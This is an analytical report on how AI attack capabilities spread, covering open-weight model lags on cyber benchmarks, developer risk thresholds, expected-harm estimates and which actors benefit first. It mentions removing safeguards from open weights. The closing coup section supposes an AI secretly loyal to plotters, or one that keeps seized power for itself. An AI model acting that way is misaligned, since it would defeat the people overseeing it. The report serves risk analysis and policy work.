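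Tucker and colleagues, writing about AI that learns from less data, point out that faked videos would cause much less trouble if making one took thousands of hours of footage. But one system already needed as few as 32 frames.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips got cheaper and algorithms needed fewer calculations.

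They illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual, who all want "Capability X". The figures below are invented and assume budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 respectively, with the cost of the capability falling a hundredfold at each stage.

| Stage | Cost of Capability X | Who can afford it | What the large investor could afford |
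|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | Nobody | A hundredth of the training X needs |
| 1 | $100 million | The large investor | Exactly enough for X |
| 2 | $1 million | The company too | 100 times what X needs |
| 3 | $10,000 | Everyone | 10,000 times what X needs |

By the time an individual can afford a model with a given level of capability, a large investor's model is well past it. AI improves much more slowly than spending on it rises, so spending 10,000 times as much won't make a model 10,000 times as good, but that model will probably have abilities that actors with less money cannot match. A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first at a few large companies, and Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before it spreads. They note that specialised biological models can be an exception because some need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the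 shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as the language model GPT-3.

A lead in AI matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a rich developer can hardly do better than a poor one. Writing a passable scam email may be close to its ceiling too. Breaking into a well-defended network is more competitive, and a small advantage over the defenders can decide the result.

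### Why the wait is months and not years

If everyone's budget stays the same and everyone trains their own models, the time between the large investor and a smaller one is

wait in years = log(ratio of their budgets) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs fall at that rate, about 3.2-fold each year, somebody with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be four years behind. The fall in the image program's cost implies a lag of about three and a half years.

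Leaders' budgets are growing, however. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year and the computing power used to train them rises fivefold. A dollar spent on chips buys only 49 per cent more performance each year. If an actor had a fixed budget and relied on cheaper chips alone, the leaders' advantage in computing power would grow nearly fortyfold in three years. Better algorithms would help, but Pilz and colleagues observe that leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret.

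People who misuse AI rarely train it, so the cost of training need not delay them for long. They pay for a company's service or download an open-weight model, and a capable state might steal one. A developer that publishes its weights has in effect paid for everyone's training, much as the Soviet Union and China paid for other people's rifles. Anyone who downloads the model is then only as far behind the frontier as its developer.

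Developers with less computing can follow the leaders quite closely. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, on which the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing as GPT-5, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. If the computing needed for a given ability fell at the rate implied by GPT-3, an elevenfold saving would have taken about two years. Either the estimate is wrong, or the computing needed now falls faster, or matching an existing model is much easier than being the first to reach its level.

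### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) has the most thorough measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI matched each open model to the closed model closest to it in performance and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

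AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would match the unusually large improvements that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A partial answer came within weeks, when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview's release.

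Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is far from reliable. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), it never achieved the most serious result, which the best models achieved about half the time. The lag therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a model to succeed once or most of the time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed, but closed models remained better at sustaining long operations.

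AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares Moonshot's next model with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new networks with stronger security. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's two Astra models had already done so in every completed run. Much as in the three-actor example, open models reached June's level after the leaders had passed it.

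Other estimates differ slightly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a separate analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, used a different open model, GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from about three in the October 2025 estimate listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a longer lag on tests with private questions.

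| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | About 5 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |

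Results on public and private tests may differ because developers tune open models to well-known tests, or because the test questions end up in the models' training data. If so, public tests make open models look closer to the leading models than they are.

A lag in months can also misrepresent the gap in capability. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, but the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. The figures differ partly because the best score rises in jumps. If an open model matches the best score from just before a recent jump, it is only a short time behind but still has the whole jump to make up.

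### What a fixed level of performance costs

Running a model also costs money, but the price has fallen fast. Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year, and the yearly fall for other scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. A job that cost $100 would cost $1.23 after two years at the slowest rate and 6 cents at the rate for science questions. The data end in March 2025, and the fastest falls were recent, so Epoch was unsure that they would last. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of a 40-fold fall, so most of it must come from smaller and more efficient models, and perhaps from sellers accepting lower profits.

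In AISI's newer data on cyber tasks, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks about five months after Opus 4.5's release. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. These were probably the easier tasks, and V4-Pro did much worse on the simulated networks. But the comparison holds the tasks fixed and lets the price change, as Hanson's data series would have to.

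The saving would hardly matter to many attackers, because AI made up less than a fifth of the cost in the earlier break-in example. Whether a capable model will help them at all probably matters more than its price.

A model that runs on a home computer is especially useful to someone who wants to hide what they are doing, because no company can see their requests. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in practice may be longer.

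The strongest open models are far too big for this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of its predecessor, Kimi K3, as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 44 of those graphics cards, which would cost up to $110,000, or eleven times the whole budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale. Most people would have to rent computers or pay a company to host the model, and would lose some privacy and leave a record of payment.

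### Restricted releases and missing training data

A developer can change who gets a capability, and when, without changing what it costs to train. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in early November, 21 weeks after Fable 5. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, it took about seven months for the ability to spread from selected organisations to anyone who could run a very large model.

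A company that withholds a capability can delay its spread only until someone else offers it. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI found to be nearly as good at hacking. OpenAI added its own safeguards. If it had published the weights instead, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview would have given defenders a head start of about two weeks.

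Safeguards on an open-weight model are much weaker. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI warned that people running GLM-5.2 on their own computers could get round its safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so it can't be shut down the way police could close Webstresser.

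Moonshot tried to reduce hacking ability itself by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Presumably a model that gets much better at programming in general also gets better at hacking, even if its developer leaves cyberattack material out of its training.

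The reduction could still matter in a long attack, because the success rates of the stages multiply. Over five stages at these rates, the chance of completing the attack would fall from 61 to 35 per cent. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks after the reduction.

Moonshot did this voluntarily. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that the White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models was also voluntary and apparently did not yet cover open-weight ones.

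### Rules about who gets help

Several developers have published thresholds, meaning model abilities that would require them to add protections. Most of the biological thresholds specify who must not get help. Anterola and colleagues set out the wording side by side in July 2026, using the versions dated in the table.

| Developer | Lower biological threshold | Higher biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
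|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Significant help with known types of weapon for people with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help for groups such as expert-backed teams to do far more damage than Covid-19 did | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
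| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": meaningful help for novices to make known threats | "Critical": help for experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or AI that does all the work itself | "High": AI that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful flaws. "Critical": AI that attacks well-defended targets without human help |

The lower biological thresholds mainly concern the access effect, where less capable people gain access to known dangers. The higher thresholds concern the performance effect, where people who are already capable can do more than anyone has done before.

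The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as new models are released, so small gains from one model to the next add up.

Thresholds that use words like "significant" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower biological threshold, and that it would probably revise the wording, but by September it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could give this kind of help. OpenAI has treated several models as High in biology as a precaution, without definite proof. The evidence on its cyber thresholds has since been clearer, with AISI saying in December that its results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's decision to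 rate both Astra models Critical.

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks, meaning those that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In the formula for expected harm, these laws specify the damage, while most of the biological thresholds specify the actors, and neither the laws nor the thresholds put a number on how likely an attack must be.

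California's law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, according to Anterola and colleagues. A developer that sets vague thresholds is therefore harder to catch breaking them.

Two releases in April 2026 show what a threshold can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones but triggered no threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyber. Anthropic was still the more cautious of the two, since it kept its model from the public altogether. A written threshold may matter less for making a company careful than for letting outsiders know in advance what the company has promised.

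### From thresholds to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to put these rules on one scale by estimating the extra cyberattack damage a model would cause in a year. They estimated the damage under public access through the developer's own service, then multiplied it by an *exposure* factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

For public access to a model like Mythos Preview, they estimated $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. They then asked how far exposure would have to fall to bring this below the laws' $1 billion:

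$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = about 1.5 per cent

A programme could pass while admitting far more than 1.5 per cent of users, even half the public, if it kept out nearly every attacker. It could also fail after admitting only one person in a thousand, if most of those were criminals. To prove it had passed, a company would need to know how often its identity checks let the wrong people in, how often users got round its safeguards, and how well it protected the weights from theft.

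The 1.5 per cent figure depends on inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose, including the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the effect of each kind of release. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a target for audits to check, not a forecast. Changing only a few assumptions alters the figure considerably.

| Assumption | Extra harm a year | Exposure that brings it to $1 billion |
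|---|---|---|
| Their central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $136 billion | 0.7% |
| AI defences cancel three-quarters of the extra harm from phishing and other common attacks | $30.7 billion | 3.3% |
| AI defences cancel all of that harm | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

Their central estimate assumes AI does not help defenders at all. About 73 per cent of the harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware, where they think AI defences are most developed.

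The comparison with the law is also loose. California's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is the total for a year of attacks, most of them small. A million frauds of $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, but none would be a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point.

They are most confident that public access to AI adds more than $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, which holds at every estimate of total cybercrime they considered. Even at the lowest estimate, their guess about how much AI adds would have to be nearly 14 times too high for this conclusion to be wrong. An error that large is possible, since nobody has measured most of the inputs. They are less sure that restricted access keeps the added cost below $1 billion. It does at their central estimate, but might not if cybercrime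 costs more than they think.

They also propose a simpler rule that does not rely on these dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete The Last Ones within a fixed computing limit. To rule out luck, the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero. But with the method they chose, one success is enough to put it above zero, so a single lucky run would trigger the rule.

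Kimi K3's one success in ten would therefore have triggered the rule. Moonshot could have added safeguards to its own service, but once the weights were public, people running their own copies could have removed those safeguards. An open-weight model therefore has to be tested before release. Anterola and colleagues note that no official body yet has the power to enforce such a shared threshold.

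## Which actors gain first

Most of the AI developers' lower biological thresholds concern help for novices, and the higher ones concern help for experts. It is unclear which group AI helps more. AI might *level* skill by supplying what beginners lack, as a satnav does when it helps a visitor more than a taxi driver who knows every street. Beginners would then gain most and start to catch up with experts. But AI might instead *multiply* skill, so that people get more out of it the more they already know. A power saw does this, because it lets a carpenter build more cabinets but is little help to a beginner who doesn't know how to build one. In that case, experts and rich organisations would gain most.

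### What each hypothesis predicts

Under pure levelling, a person with AI performs at their own level or the AI's, whichever is higher. Suppose three people have skills of 5, 30 and 80 at some task, and the AI has a skill of 40. With its help they perform at 40, 40 and 80, so the expert gains nothing until the AI becomes better than the expert. If AI instead multiplies everyone's skill by 1.5, they perform at 7.5, 45 and 120, and the beginner gains only 2.5 points.

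The table applies this to RAND's five classes of attacker, with insiders separate from criminal syndicates.

| Class | If AI levels skill | If AI multiplies skill |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Gain most, and begin to manage what used to take a professional | Gain almost nothing |
| OC2: lone professionals | Gain a lot in subjects they don't know | Attack more targets in the same time |
| OC3: criminal syndicates | Gain less, and may lose customers who no longer need them | Gain a lot, as each member does the work of several |
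| OC3: insiders | Gain a lot, since they have access and may lack only skill | Gain little unless they are already skilled |
| OC4: standard state operations | Gain little until AI is better than their specialists | Gain more than criminals do |
| OC5: top state operations | Gain last | Gain most |

Which actor gains most depends on whether the gain is measured as a relative increase or as the number of additional successes. If AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 to 4 per cent and an expert's from 50 to 75 per cent, the beginner's chance quadruples while the expert's rises by half. But over 100 attempts each, the beginner would average three more successes and the expert 25 more.

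*AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, a news article in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, quotes a security company's head of product, who thinks novices get the more noticeable advantage because they start from nothing. But someone who starts from nearly nothing can improve many times over and still be bad at hacking. The article relies mostly on the opinions of people who sell security products, so it is weak evidence either way.

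### What studies of ordinary work find

Researchers have tested the two hypotheses much more thoroughly in offices than among criminals, and most of the experiments support levelling. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI, the gap shrank by about three-quarters, to 0.14. The more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for example by giving it more detailed instructions, which helps explain why a gap remained.

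Cruces and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, which had conflicting results about who benefits from AI. An AI assistant helped novice customer-support agents resolve about a third more issues per hour but made little difference to the most experienced agents. When Kenyan entrepreneurs got business advice from AI, however, the strong performers did better and the weak ones did worse. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, mainly the experienced ones gained. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that less experienced programmers use AI more, so counting users is a poor way to find out who benefits, and this applies to criminals who use AI too.

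*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) attributes the disagreement to the "judgement burden", the expertise a person needs to tell good AI output from bad before using it. The Kenyan entrepreneurs all got similar advice, and their results depended on which parts they followed. The customer-support assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so its users had less to judge.

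Dang and Nguyen tested the idea on first-year economics students, whose tutor checked AI-generated study materials before releasing them. As they had predicted, about three-quarters of the average gain in marks came from the bottom fifth of the class. But no group received unchecked materials, so perhaps any extra materials would have helped the weakest students most.

The idea fits the biology trials quite well. Zhang and colleagues found large gains for beginners on computer problems, while Hong and colleagues found no clear effect on how many participants, some of whom had followed bad advice, finished laboratory work. The idea also suggests that levelling among attackers should appear first where users need little judgement of their own. Someone who buys a finished tool relies on the seller's judgement, and an AI agent that tries to break into a website can usually check whether it has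 succeeded, so its user may not need to judge anything. A beginner in a laboratory, however, may wait days for a result and then misread it.

### SaferAI's nine attacks

Murray and colleagues compared the tiers directly in a SaferAI study published in December 2025. For nine kinds of attack, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage.

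They used two sets of 40 hacking tasks to specify how good the AI was. The best AI of the time could solve about 55 per cent of one set and 12.5 per cent of the other. Estimators had to say, for example, how much more often an attack would succeed if attackers had AI that could solve a particular task.

Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine attacks, a criminal gang's use of ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, which still required 50 estimates from each of them. They gave their figures, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's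 figures for implausible ones.

The table shows how the AI of late 2025 changed the estimates.

| Attacker | Attack | Chance of success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Deceptive messages | Up | Up, by the largest multiple |
| OC2 | Data theft | No improvement | Up |
| OC2 | Breaking in and selling the access | Up | Up |
| OC3 | Knocking services offline | Up | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Up | Up |
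| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Up | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Up | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Up | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage | No improvement | Down |

Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the middle rows, although the top and bottom rows look like levelling, with amateurs gaining most and leading states gaining nothing. They also looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on bigger victims, but the ransomware estimates showed no clear sign of this and the infrastructure estimates were mixed.

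The two drops in damage are probably not real. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead attackers or get in their way, which is possible, but a leading state could stop using a tool that hindered it. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which can lower an average by itself. For example, if an attack does $1 million of damage in nine years out of ten and $91 million in the tenth, the average is $10 million a year. An estimator who thinks AI will double the damage in a normal year but forgets the bad year will put the average at $2 million.

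The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human ones. On the one attack that both groups assessed, their probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times as large. The human experts were not entirely reliable either, as one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it.

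All comparisons between tiers therefore depend on one language model's guesses. Murray and colleagues also included only attacks in which they expected AI to help, so it is not surprising that it helped in seven of nine. They left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. The study therefore can't show that amateurs have become able to do something they never could before, which is what levelling predicts and what people worry about most. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and these gaps support that warning.

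Other models give clearer answers, but those answers depend partly on the models' assumptions. Anterola and colleagues built an illustrative model in which most of the extra damage comes from low-skilled attackers who make many attempts, and little comes from states. This result depends partly on which kinds of attack they assumed AI makes more likely to succeed.

The NCSC made a similar comparison by expert judgement in January 2024. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* sorted attackers into three groups and rated how much AI would help each with different tasks over the next two years. It expected the least skilled to gain most at deceiving people. It expected novices to gain moderately at making hacking tools and organised criminals and moderately capable states to gain minimally, while the leading states might gain because they could have enough examples to train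 their own AI. It expected novices to gain nothing at getting further into a network after breaking in. AI might therefore narrow the gap between attackers at some tasks and widen it at others, and the middle group would sometimes gain least.

### Lone individuals

AI can increase the expected harm from lone attackers by helping them plan, which makes an attack easier and mainly raises its chance of success. It can also encourage them, which makes them more likely to want to attack and mainly raises the number of attempts.

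On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had talked to an AI "girlfriend", a chatbot called Sarai, about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth, and a British court later convicted him of treason. The chatbot's role was mainly encouragement, since the plan required little expert advice.

In January 2025, a serving American soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla just before it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only information that was already public, along with warnings. The soldier had served in the special forces, so this is not a clear case of AI making a beginner capable.

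Neither case shows that the attack depended on AI. When many people use chatbots, some attackers will be among them by chance. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots and one in ten million would attack somebody in a given year anyway. Then ten attackers a year would be chatbot users, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. If a chatbot talked somebody out of an attack, it would not make the news, because there would be no attack to report.

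AI's help with planning probably matters least for the most common attacks. A person with a knife or a car needs no instructions and has long been able to look up a target online. AI can search faster and summarise the results, but it can also make things up, and a lone attacker has no colleague to notice the mistake. More ambitious attacks leave more room for AI to help, but they also require practical skill and materials that a chatbot can't supply.

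Encouragement is harder to assess. People usually become violent extremists through a mix of friends, family, grievances and chance, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can reproduce this process. Most people also resist persuasion, even when the message is aimed at them. But someone like Chail, who confides in a chatbot about a plan to kill, may have no friend who would object. The chatbot could do some good by objecting, but if it agreed, it could do harm without providing any information that a safety test would count as dangerous.

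The logs that a company's chatbot keeps are an odd disadvantage for lone attackers, whose main protection is that they tell nobody.

### Small groups

Extremist groups already use AI to make, translate and transcribe propaganda. *Voice of Khorasan*, an English-language magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has encouraged its readers to use AI tools. But extremist groups' known use of AI has been mostly small in scale, with little visible effect.

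This fits how such groups have treated technology before. They took up newspapers, television and social media early, because terrorism depends on publicity, but they have mostly kept to familiar weapons. Even for publicity, AI has drawbacks. A jihadist movement that claims religious authority may lose some of it if followers learn that it used AI to write a sermon. AI also helps everyone else produce more material, so each group's messages face more competition for attention. And some groups operate in places where few people are online, such as Chad, where about 13 per cent of people used the internet in 2025.

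AI that does the work of a group's members would be a bigger change. As Shapiro's account of secrecy implies, a group that needs fewer people has fewer to pay, supervise and keep quiet. It also has fewer pairs of members who might quarrel, since ten people form 45 pairs and three people form three.

Cybercrime is the best place to look for this change, because so much of the work happens on computers. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe an extreme version, the "crime-gang-in-a-box", in which AI agents let one person run a criminal business that once needed staff. They studied online forums used by criminals and would-be criminals, with data up to July 2026, and found little sign of this happening. Agents mostly did dull administrative work and ran fake accounts. In October, however, the hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites showed that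 one person could leave almost all of a campaign to agents.

Hughes and colleagues also found a reason why newcomers might not want to work alone. Many value the company and shared identity of a hacking community as much as the knowledge they get from it. One forum user complained that people came there for human interaction and could talk to a chatbot elsewhere. If the same is true of extremists, replacing members with software would remove part of the reason people join the group.

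A group can use AI for work that its members dislike or for expertise that none of them has. AI would help most when the missing expert is the person the group would find hardest to recruit. An expert with a good career has more to lose by joining and more reason to go to the police. AI would help less when the group lacks someone willing to do a practical task, such as renting a van.

### Criminal organisations

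Criminals who want money have better reasons than terrorists to try AI early. They can measure the result in money, and a fraud that brings in $1,200 for every $1,000 spent is worth repeating. A fraudster can also cheaply try two versions of a message on 1,000 people each and keep the one that earns more, but someone planning a single attack can't run such a test. A partial success still brings in money, and the profits can buy better tools. A criminal who fails usually loses some money and time, whereas a terrorist group may lose its members.

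According to Hughes and colleagues, new hacking techniques rarely come from the criminal underground, which lacks the research money and skills to develop them. Criminals are better at adapting mature commercial products and making money from them. They may therefore adopt AI before terrorists do, but after legitimate companies have worked out how to use it.

The forum data broadly support this account. Hughes and colleagues began with about 98,000 discussion threads posted between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, and read more than 3,000 closely. AI had caught on mainly in fraud and low-paid schemes that criminals had already automated, such as romance scams, fake social media accounts and websites full of advertising. One reason is that collecting the money, dealing with customers and avoiding bans had always taken more effort in these businesses than writing code.

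AI helped skilled users more than beginners with technical work, as the judgement burden predicts. People who could already program used chatbots to save time, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the AI's code was wrong, and ready-made criminal software usually served them better. Criminals began to use Claude widely for programming in early 2026, but newcomers kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI. Others finished a project with AI's help but couldn't make money from it.

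These findings are evidence against the idea that AI had made large numbers of beginners into capable hackers by mid-2026. They provide little evidence about criminal organisations, though, because Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. Professional gangs talk in private, and someone with a profitable new method has good reason not to post it. The data also end before September, when the NCSC began to see a marked rise in attacks that used AI.

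Beginners may gain later, as customers. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that skilled criminals would get round the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices, though from a low base. AI would make the sellers more capable first, and their tools would then narrow the skill gap for customers, much as Webstresser's owners once did without AI. The number of capable actors could then rise quickly, but they would all depend on a few sellers whom police could arrest.

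Competition may limit how much the criminals earn. If the same victims receive ten times as many fraudulent messages, they have no more money to lose, and some will become more suspicious. Some of the fraudsters in the forum data complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of to them. Lower profits per victim can still lead to more harm, because fraudsters may respond by contacting more people.

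### States

States have three advantages even if everyone eventually gets the same AI. A government may get access to a model early, by paying for it, demanding it or stealing it. It can apply the model to many projects at once. And it already employs people who can tell whether the model's answers are any good.

Scale alone can make the same proportional improvement much more valuable to a larger actor. If AI let every team do twice as much, a leading state that runs 100 OC4 operations a year could run another 100, while a gang that used to manage one such attack could manage one more, although both would have doubled their output.

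In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would "harness the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations". These states had the money, expertise and good training data, whereas most other groups would have to adapt commercial or open-weight models. In this forecast, AI mostly multiplies the capabilities actors already have. Outsiders can't check the judgement because it is based partly on secret intelligence.

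The NCSC thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Two OpenAI models have since taken over AISI's hardest test network by themselves. That test was easier than a real attack, so it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But if a model can do the expert's work by itself, states gain less of an advantage from having experts. Access to the best model without its safeguards then matters more, and states are still better placed to get it.

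A large gain in capability need not lead to a similar gain in harm, because states often refrain from attacks they could already carry out. A government that could shut off a rival's electricity may hold back because it fears retaliation, and easier hacking does not remove that fear. Easier hacking may matter more for spying, which states do all the time and seldom expect to lead to war. The access effect could also apply to weaker states, as it does to amateurs, and bring some of them to a level that only the leading states had reached before.

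### A small group inside a state

A president, a general or the head of an AI company may already have all the money and expertise they could use. Their main obstacle to seizing power illegally is usually that they need other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep paying the soldiers, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. In August 1991, for example, an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within days, after an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament.

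If AI systems could do enough of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that controlled those systems would need far fewer willing people to seize power. Suppose a coup requires 100 people in important positions, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is about 0.6 per cent. If AI reduced the number to ten, the chance would be about 60 per cent. Real decisions aren't independent, because people watch what others do, so support for a coup can collapse or spread suddenly. But with fewer people involved, there would still be fewer chances for someone to refuse.

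A group could get this control in several ways. A head of state could order the building of AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that a government buys. Or a few people could have sole use of AI so much better than everyone else's that nobody could stop them. In each case the people who gain first are few and already powerful, whereas the usual worry about AI concerns amateurs.

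A serious objection is that the plotters would still depend on the AI. They would have to trust it to take power and then hand it over, and they would have removed most of the people who could have kept it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might still attempt a coup.

The AI might also refuse orders. Copies of one model are likely to react similarly, so the developer's decisions about which orders the model should follow could matter more than the consciences of thousands of soldiers. That would be reassuring if the developer had trained the model to refuse illegal orders and nobody could secretly change it, but alarming if the developer was involved in the plot.

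The argument also assumes that AI controls more weapons and public services than it does now. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a government would have to replace many of them before their refusal to take part stopped mattering. Other parts of the state, and rival companies, would probably have capable AI as well. These obstacles make an AI-enabled coup less likely in the near future, but they would weaken as governments automated more of their work for ordinary reasons such as saving money.

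### The evidence for each actor

The table sorts the evidence by actor and type of harm. "Observed" means such actors have used AI for that purpose, whether or not it made a difference. "Supported by trials" means experiments have shown AI helping with relevant work, and "conjectured" means there is only an argument.

| Actor | Propaganda | Fraud and hacking | Biological weapons | Violence or seizing power |
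|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Supported by trials of AI persuasion | Observed, in the October 2026 campaign | Supported by trials for computer tasks; conjectured for a finished weapon | Observed, for both planning and encouragement |
| Small groups | Observed, among extremists | Observed, but not among terrorists | Conjectured | Conjectured |
| Criminal organisations | Conjectured, as a service for hire | Observed | Conjectured | Conjectured |
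| States | Observed, as at DC Weekly | Observed, mainly in spying | Supported by trials of experts' written work; otherwise conjectured | Conjectured |
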